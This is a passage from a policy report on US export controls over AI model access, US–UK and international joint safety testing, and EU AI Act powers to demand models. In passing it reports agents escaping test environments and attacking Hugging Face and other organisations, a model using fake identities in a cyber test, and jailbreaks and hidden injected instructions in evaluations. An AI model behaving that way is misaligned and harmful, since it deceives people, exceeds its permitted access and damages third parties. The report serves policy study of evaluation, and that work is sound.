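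Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal a great deal about it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities in this way. Harvard Law Review answers with the example of object code. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a compiled program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The comparison is persuasive for a foreign user in California but weaker for one in Geneva, because the deemed-export rule applies only inside the United States. For the user in Geneva, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic was sending the model abroad even though it stayed on the company's servers.

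Commerce might have had a better case if it had controlled the models' answers. Rozenshtein suggests that particular outputs could qualify as technology if someone needs them to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The developer clearly releases its model's answers to the user. But the order applied to the models as a whole, including their harmless answers. To use this theory to defend a total ban, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop dangerous answers.

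The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument by giving BIS power over remote access to controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips in November. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power. The bill is reasonable evidence of this but not proof, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The November rule was the second time in six months that BIS had claimed power over remote access, although it covers chips and not models.

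### The lawsuit and the missing general rule

A court could have resolved some of these questions. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. It also claimed that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority, and asked the court to cancel the order.

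Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, reported the dismissal on 31 July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore ended without a judgment on whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce has not had to give up its interpretation.

Commerce had also not turned the order into a general rule on models by mid-July. The four House members had asked whether it would send similar letters to other developers or start a formal rulemaking. On 17 July, Spencer Fane still found no industry-wide standard and no defined criteria for reimposing the controls. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use a temporary category on its control list to publish a control with technical limits. A joint centre might prefer even a strict rule of this kind, because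 its lawyers could then tell in advance which models were likely to need a licence.

### Foreign testers and model access

Under Commerce's interpretation, a foreign national would need a licence to send prompts through a public API to a model covered by the order, even if she had no access to its weights. This would apply whether the centre was in California, where her use would be a deemed export, or in Geneva, where it would be an ordinary export. The June order also made no general exception for allied governments. UK AISI's British testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but on the order's terms they would have needed a licence to send it another prompt. (UK AISI later lost access to Mythos 5.1, a successor model.) Because licensing can depend on nationality, some of a centre's staff could be allowed to use a model while their colleagues were not.

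Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies that foreign employees may reach a controlled model indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents that call its API. Testing centres use such tools constantly. If a Chinese researcher at a centre started an automated test that sent 5,000 prompts to a controlled American model, the centre could be giving her access even though she never logged in to the model. The centre would need separate permissions for each model, and probably for each nationality.

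American staff could run the tests and give their foreign colleagues only the findings. This would avoid foreign access to the model, but it might not be enough if BIS treated individual outputs as technology. Testers often work with safeguards switched off, which makes controlled information more likely to appear in the transcripts, so someone would have to review them before foreign staff read them. A summary with scores and error rates would be much safer, although the foreign partner would have to trust the Americans' account of what the model did.

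Another possible solution is for Commerce to name the joint centre in an annex and exempt its foreign employees, as it did for the approved organisations in the letter of 26 June. The exemption would need careful wording, because a tester on loan from a Chinese ministry might legally remain the ministry's employee. Commerce could also remove the centre from the annex at any time. A suspension as long as the one in June would take up most of the 20 business days that are considered appropriate for a model evaluation under the EU's code.

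Even with a licence, the centre would need the developer's consent. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to an earlier Mythos model. MacCarthy and Schonander favour talks between American and Chinese experts on testing methods, but would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda because the idea is politically toxic in Washington.

The dispute began over how serious a bypass must be before a government should act, and rival governments could still work on that question. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can use it in a real attack, and how easily others can find it. American and Chinese experts could develop a public version of the scale and test it on open-weight models,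 with little risk of needing an export licence.

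## US–UK testing of frontier models

Britain and the United States have gone further than any other two governments in testing frontier models together. They are close allies, and their institutes have examined the same models before release, so a joint centre should be easier for them than for the United States and China. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic released a model that UK AISI had not been allowed to test, and the White House reportedly asked two developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them.

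### The memorandum of 2024

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and British Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. Such memoranda normally create no legal duties. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, do technical research together and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. They also intended to explore staff exchanges and to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

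This condition covers national laws, including the EAR, and contracts, including the agreements under which developers let an institute see unreleased models. The memorandum therefore gave neither institute a right to anything that a licensing officer or a developer chose to withhold. The AI Security Institute's website described the agreement as one to "share model access" too, but the government's summary mentions only information. Staff exchanges could also involve deemed exports.

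Neither that summary nor the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* mentions a joint budget. Each government pays for its own institute, so it can change that institute's work without asking the other, as the US did when it shifted CAISI towards national security.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The institutes had planned one test of a public model but soon went further. Both tested two models before their release in autumn 2024: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They published a joint report on Sonnet in November and another on o1 in December.

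Each institute ran its own tests with its own staff. The tests covered biology, cyber security, and software and AI development, and for Sonnet they also covered safeguards. The institutes gave their findings to the developers before launch and later published scores and a general account of their methods. Some of the British cyber tasks stayed private.

According to the joint report on Sonnet, the model ranked differently on the two institutes' cyber tests. It solved 32.5 per cent of the public challenges used by the American institute, slightly fewer than the 35 per cent solved by the best earlier model. On UK AISI's "apprentice" level tasks it solved 36 per cent, while the best model it was compared with solved 29 per cent. A government with only one of these results might have misjudged whether Sonnet was an advance. OpenAI's o1 solved 45 per cent of the American challenges, more than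 either Sonnet or the best earlier model. Both institutes also got past Sonnet's safeguards, the American one mostly with jailbreaks that were already public.

Two rival governments could copy this division of labour, since neither institute has to reveal its private tasks to the other. But both institutes need access to the model, so an American developer would have to let a foreign government test an unreleased product. Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to do that for Britain in 2024.

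The institutes have since partly specialised. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, while UK AISI had attacked its safeguards against biological misuse. Both governments later worked on Fable 5's safeguards, though the British contribution seems to have been larger. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the developers' published reports on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This may understate the American work, because CAISI could have reported classified or sensitive findings privately. According to The Indian Express, UK AISI was again working with the US government and developers, including Google, to assess new models in October.

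### Voluntary access on both sides

UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). It has no legal power to demand a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned such powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

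The public also has no complete list of the models that UK AISI has tested. In January 2026 an MP asked which developers had followed Google DeepMind in giving the institute early access, and the government said it did not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers may have good reasons for withholding this information, such as protecting a company's launch plans, but without it outsiders will find it hard to tell when the institute has lost access.

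The American agreements are also voluntary. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) links the new agreements to official alarm over Anthropic's first Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed its web page on these agreements the same month without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The British institute may still receive those assessments privately, but other governments and independent researchers can no longer check them.

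### The exclusion from Mythos 5.1

The voluntary system served Britain well until September 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing in April, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In June, four days after Commerce barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had used both models before their release to identify risks (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

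Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, announcing that it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. The Cabinet Office responded that, only the week before, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release. At least one American developer was therefore still allowing foreign testing.

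In a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic "made clear at the time of the release" to the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter, which also says that the institute talked to Anthropic every day. Anthropic had not told the institute the reason for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

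Three explanations are possible, but none has firm public evidence. One is that Washington asked for the exclusion. Some British officials suspected this, but the Financial Times could not confirm it, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an article in the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika that relays the newspaper's report. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the suspicion as fact. Anthropic's announcement gives it some support, because the company said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more "domestic and international partners". A company free to choose its own testers would hardly need to do that. But coordination could mean anything from a firm instruction to Anthropic's own caution after the June order.

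Another explanation is that Anthropic resented the institute's work. In July UK AISI had reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, and the model had used fake identities in a cyber test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) mentions both events but notes that Anthropic had not linked them. The breadth of the restriction counts against this explanation, since Anthropic would not have needed to exclude every other foreign organisation to punish one critic.

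The remaining possibility is that export law required the exclusion, but no public evidence shows this. Commerce had withdrawn the June order two months earlier, and neither Anthropic nor de Zoete mentioned a licence. An is-informed letter can't be ruled out completely, because the government need not publish one, but an informal understanding between Anthropic and the government fits the known facts better. For UK AISI, the effect was the same as a licence refusal, except that it had no decision to appeal and no published rule to study.

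British officials had worried about losing access before this. According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office wanted an urgent assessment of that risk. After the release of Mythos 5.1, officials feared that reviews of frontier AI would become "the sole province of Washington", as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) puts it.

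### The White House's request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan's summary, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not reply to either outlet.

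The request is consistent with President Trump's voluntary framework of June, which also put the government ahead of other trusted partners. The request did not necessarily rule out British testing before public release, since UK AISI could still test a model if American agencies finished early. Something like this may have happened with GPT-6 Astra, if the official was right that the policy applied to every model. But a developer in a hurry might release a model as soon as the American agencies finished, and UK AISI would then get it at the same time as paying customers.

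American officials had a plausible security reason for testing first. A model that can find unknown software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional tester makes a leak a little more likely. This argument is weaker for UK AISI, which had already tested several such models. UK AISI might also have found flaws that the Americans missed, and a delay would leave less time to fix them before release.

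It is unclear how many models the request affected. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report. ITPro initially described the request as a refusal to let UK AISI test the companies' new models, but also reported that the institute had tested recent models in the GPT-6 range.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had reversed its position. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, he credited discussions at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.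 Access seems to have depended on senior politicians and a royal invitation, neither of which the 2024 memorandum provided for.

The announcement does not make clear what access Britain regained. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not among the two companies in the reported request. He did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. He also spoke of working to "retain" access, and ministers had never confirmed that UK AISI had lost it more widely. No text of an agreement with Washington has appeared.

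Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The White House must have made its request before Politico learned of it. Nearly six weeks passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's speech.

Narayan was cautious about the future. He told Bloomberg that someone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

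### Why a larger budget did not secure access

UK AISI has much more funding than its American counterpart. CAISI, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That is roughly one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which would therefore be about $80 million. The Star reports that the government money behind UK AISI totals £360 million, or about $480 million. It does not state the period, but the sum would last six years at $80 million a year. Transformer estimated in July that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. These estimates may cover different years or count different funds.

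This money paid for good testers and software, and their work gave developers a reason to cooperate. Even a bigger budget would not have given Britain authority over American companies. Developers can usually please both governments, but when the two disagree, an American company has far more to lose by offending Washington. Anthropic had learned from the June order how quickly the US government could shut down its products.

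CAISI also had little authority. Transformer says it was sidelined in decisions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, although its staff had reportedly tested Anthropic's models days before the shutdown. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. An official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. UK AISI's formal partner was therefore a small technical office, while the request to withhold models came from elsewhere in the government. A joint-centre agreement would need signatures from the people who control access, who in Washington in 2026 included the National Cyber Director.

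Parliament could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain. Companies that wanted British customers would then have a stronger reason to cooperate with UK AISI. But the law could not cancel an American licence requirement. An American developer that could not comply with both laws would probably withdraw from the British market, because that would be safer than breaking American law.

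Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a private industry of British evaluators and to lead research on subjects such as verifying what AI agents have done. They also point to Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, which several national institutes, including the American one, already use. The US government cannot take Inspect away from Britain, and because the software is published, it generally falls outside the EAR. A joint centre could use it from the first day with staff of any nationality, at least on open-weight models.

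### The Alignment Project

UK AISI has found it easier to raise money with partners than to share models with them. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a research grant programme, with about £15 million. The Canadian AI Safety Institute joined as a government partner. Other backers included two British public research funders, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which offered computing power. OpenAI later pledged £5.6 million and Microsoft also joined, which helped to bring the total to £27 million. According to the British government, the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

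The Project comes closer to pooled funding than the US–UK memorandum does, because several backers support one programme of grants. It is still not a joint centre, because the researchers stay at their own universities and companies and the partners have not set up a shared laboratory or testing staff. The American contributions came from companies and foundations, so the US government did not have to approve a budget for the Project.

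The work also creates fewer problems under export law, because much of it can qualify as fundamental research or use open-weight models. But a grantee who needed an unreleased American model would face the same obstacles as UK AISI. Anthropic and OpenAI helped fund the Project, but this did not give the British government a right to test their models. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI little more than a year after joining the Project.

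Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer that UK AISI not become a research funder. They worry about overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most valuable asset, and think it should concentrate on work that other bodies cannot do. A joint centre with a small staff would face the same choice about whether to fund research. Grants are easier to share across borders than models, but the people best able to judge grant applications are often the ones who run the tests.

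## Joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States also belong to a wider network of government institutes, which has published three joint tests of AI models. The members share no laboratory or budget, and China is not among them. They have avoided most export questions, mainly because they usually test open-weight models.

### Members and meetings

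US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the network in May 2024 in Seoul, where several governments signed a statement on cooperation in AI safety science. The network began work in San Francisco that November. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, and describes them as technical organisations. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany had signed the Seoul statement and were potential members, but Kenya filled the last place.

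In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network was the latest body to drop "safety" from its name (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*), after the British and American institutes did so earlier that year.

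The members later met in Seoul and produced a document on good testing practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. But they seem to have stopped publishing joint tests. As of October 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) had found none after the July 2025 exercise. By then, the members used the network mainly to agree on methods.

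### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot on Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used public tests, at least two of which were probably too easy for the model. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), that did not matter much, because the institutes wanted to learn how to test together.

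The American, British and Singaporean teams gave the model the same set of school maths problems, with eight worked examples. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet the Americans recorded 96.4 per cent correct answers and Singapore only 89.9 per cent. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long an answer could be. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent. Britain's was 94.8 per cent.

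On a reading test, the scores differed because the teams gave the model different instructions. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions, and the model scored 77.5 and 73.3 respectively. None of the teams had made a mistake, but in a test for dangerous capabilities the highest score would matter most, because a determined attacker would also refine his prompts. If the United States and China tested the same model separately, their scores could differ by nine points for this reason alone, and each might suspect the other of manipulating the result.

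### The multilingual tests of early 2025

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Britain's part was a separate set of cyber tests. The main part tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large (from the French company Mistral) and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different computing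 set-ups.

Human markers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers on average and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. When Japan tested one of the models with prompts designed to override its instructions, 63.7 per cent succeeded in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English.

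The institutes also had a third model mark the answers, which would be much cheaper than human marking if it worked. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Its most common error was to accept an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful advice.

The human markers did not always agree. When a prompt received different marks in English and another language, the model had usually given different answers, but in up to a fifth of these cases the markers had judged similar answers differently. For example, the model gave similar advice in English and French on disabling copyright protection, but only the French marker thought it detailed enough to act on. Local law also affected what counted as misuse. The Canadian institute, which marked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The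 Waste Land* no longer tested misuse because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Rival governments would probably disagree more often about what counts as harmful, especially on political topics.

### The agent tests of July 2025

The network then tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led one set, in which two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks all involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Some were openly criminal, while others were harmless but required the agent to read a file or website containing a hidden instruction, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents sometimes noticed that the tools were simulated.

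One agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the other about 23 per cent. These figures do not measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some tasks, by using a tool incorrectly. The institutes used two models as markers this time, which disagreed with human markers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the language.

Britain led the other set, on cyber security. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They gave two open-weight models 119 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. All three institutes ran the same baseline to make sure their set-ups matched, and then each varied different settings.

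Most of these settings had little effect. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. One model often ran out of its text allowance on the harder challenges, but doubling the allowance hardly improved its results. Chance had a much larger effect. On the easier challenges, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57 per cent of the tasks, and the other model did so on 49 per cent. A government that ran each task only once could easily misjudge what a model can do. Five attempts per task removed most of the uncertainty that repetition could remove, and increasing the number to ten reduced it only slightly further.

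Hacking challenges suit a joint centre in one respect, because testers from rival countries would have much less to argue about when checking whether an agent found the hidden text than when judging a model's advice on copyright.

The United States did not take part in this exercise, although it had helped lead the pilot. The testers still used an American version of the harder challenges, which CAISI had published online.

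### Open weights and export law

Most of the models in these exercises had open weights, as the table shows. It leaves out the cyber tests of early 2025.

| Exercise | Models tested | Who ran the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B (open) | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Multilingual tests, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (both open) | Singapore |
| Agent tests on fraud and leaks, July 2025 | One closed and one open model, both unnamed | Singapore |
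| Agent tests on cyber security, July 2025 | Two open models, both unnamed | Britain, EU AI Office, Australia |

Published weights generally fall outside the EAR, so each institute could download its own copy and no member had to send controlled technology to another. The main testing software, Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, is also public. A country that shares unpublished material, such as the internal cyber benchmark France contributed to the second exercise, has to check its own export law first.

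Singapore ran the closed model in the fraud tests, and South Korea used it to study the effect of randomness in its answers. Seah and colleagues do not name the developer, but if it was American, an order like the one of June 2026 would have required a licence for both countries' testers.

The network has tested mostly open models, leaving out the ones that worry governments most. Llama-3.1 had been public for months before the pilot, so no finding could have delayed its release. The US–UK tests, by contrast, covered unreleased models and included biology, which none of the network's three exercises did. Testing open weights also does not measure how well a company's own filters work, because those filters run on its servers. The institutes could have used the weights for white-box tests, but in the published exercises they mainly studied the models' outputs and actions.

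### Who pays, and who runs the models

Each member pays for its own staff and computers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the network announced more than $11 million at its launch for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images or sound that AI generates. This money did not create a budget for joint tests.

Under this arrangement, members with large teams and their own computers tend to run the tests. Adan and colleagues examined what each institute did in the three exercises and found that the institutes in charge of an exercise also ran the models. Singapore and Britain had leading roles in all three. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs.

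Kenya's role grew between the multilingual exercise and the agent tests. In the first, its staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. For the second, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and set the scoring rules. The models that marked the answers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors but had little control over the marking. No published record shows that they have the right to repeat the tests on a newer model.

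Money probably doesn't fully explain Kenya's role, since Canada is rich and had a similar one. Canada may have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis, and Kenya might have too. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that published reports can't show which explanation is right, and may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

They recommend that every participant directly receive computing power and access to the models, on written terms lasting several years, and lead at least part of an exercise. Some useful work is cheap. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation in the same study, needed only about 20 hours on high-end chips for its speech recognition research, and a foundation grant paid for them. Tests of large models would cost more, but a modest common fund could let Kenya run its own tasks on open models, though the fund would not solve the licensing problem for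 closed American models.

### China's absence

China attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, but was not among the network's founders, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out. One reason is that the network grew out of the Seoul statement, which China had not signed. That can't be the only reason, because Kenya became a founder without having signed it. The US government, which was already restricting China's access to advanced chips, evidently had a large say in the membership, since Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the final list.

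China also had no obvious institute to send in 2024. In early 2025, several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to deal with their foreign counterparts. Its members reportedly include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the US Entity List, so choosing a Chinese representative could still cause legal problems.

One argument for admitting China is that a Chinese institute could join the network's tests of published models on published software with little risk of breaking export law. It could also supply expertise that the members lack. Australia ran the Mandarin tests and Canada the Cantonese ones, with the Canadian institute judging the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Chinese companies release some of the leading open-weight models, and a Chinese institute could more easily ask them about a worrying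 result. The pilot showed the value of such contact, because the three teams could explain their different maths scores only after comparing code and logs.

The main argument against admitting a Chinese institute is that members share more than their final scores. Logs from cyber tests can contain working attacks, and allied institutes would probably withhold them if a Chinese institute could read them. This would make the network less useful to its current members. The United States might also withdraw further, given CAISI's turn towards national security. A government that knows the tests in advance could help its developers train models to pass them, though this is also true of every current member with an AI industry.

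These objections are serious for cyber tests and unreleased models, but much weaker for public tests of open models. The members could invite a Chinese institute to one such exercise without admitting it to the network. Chinese researchers can already download Moonshot, Inspect and the multilingual prompts, so the members would reveal little except their logs. They would also learn whether a Chinese team running the same test gets the same score.

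## Europe's access to American models and its limits on research with China

The European Commission belongs to the same network, and since August 2026 it has had the legal power to demand access to a model, which UK AISI lacks. It was slow to use that power, and in October it was still reviewing developers' answers to its first questions. The EU's cyber security agency had to wait until September for a model that Anthropic's chosen partners received in June. The EU's own rules are the main obstacle for Europeans who want to work with China.

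### The power to demand a model

Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, national authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission does this through its AI Office.

The main provision, *Article 92* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the AI Office evaluate a model for either of two reasons. The office may check whether a developer is obeying the law if the developer's documents have not settled the question. It may also investigate a systemic risk, especially after the Act's scientific panel has raised an alert. A systemic risk is roughly a risk of serious harm across the Union from one of the most capable models.

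*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, dated 20 July 2026, lets the Commission ask for API access, source code, weights, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs when evaluating a model. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off any logging that would record what the testers did.

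The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but it must take into account any contracts they had with the developer or its competitors in the previous 12 months. This may count against some of the most experienced private evaluators.

Under *Article 101* of the Act, a developer that "intentionally or negligently" fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told the technology news site The Next Web that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", and that being based in America does not protect a company. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, if the Commission has found an apparent infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

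*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

### If Washington refuses a licence

An order like the one of June 2026 could force the developer of an American model to disobey either the Commission or the US government. This would happen if the Commission demanded access to the model and the Commerce Department refused a licence for the Commission's European staff. Neither Article 92 nor the new regulation's rules on access make an exception for foreign export controls.

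The dispute might then depend on the words "intentionally or negligently". A developer that had applied for a licence immediately could say that the US government, not the company, had withheld the model. The Commission could reply that the company knew it was refusing access, whatever its reason, and that it should not sell Europeans a model that it cannot open to inspection. That reply is persuasive for a model already on sale in Europe. In October the powers were only two months old, and no court had yet had to choose between the two arguments.

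Even if the Commission won, it might not get the model. Its heaviest sanction is to take a model off the European market, and an American order barring foreigners from using the model would already have done that. The Act applies to companies that offer a model in the EU, so a developer that never offered one there could argue that the Commission has no authority over it. Anthropic, for example, at first limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. The threat of removal would work better if Washington let Europeans buy a model but not inspect it, because the company would then have European sales to lose and a strong reason to press for a licence.

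The Commission could try to avoid the licence problem by appointing an American expert who works in the United States, since the regulation's conditions for experts concern independence and confidentiality, not nationality. But the Commission would then have to rely on the expert's account of the results, as a joint centre's foreign staff would if only their American colleagues ran the tests.

The rule on logging could cause trouble even if Washington were willing to grant a licence. The Commerce Department might well want a record of what foreign testers did with a powerful cyber model, but the Commission can order the developer not to keep one.

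### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent developers formal questions. This followed the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during tests. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public, and that the AI Office had just added 38 staff.

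Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Other accounts do not clearly separate the two sets. For example, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, applies the figure of more than 30 to all the requests. The number of companies that had to answer questions about safety is therefore uncertain, and may be much smaller. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak had reported them three days earlier.

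The Commission did not name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic in its headline. It also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, as saying that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that Chinese companies had also received requests and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, but the AI Office can then evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate.

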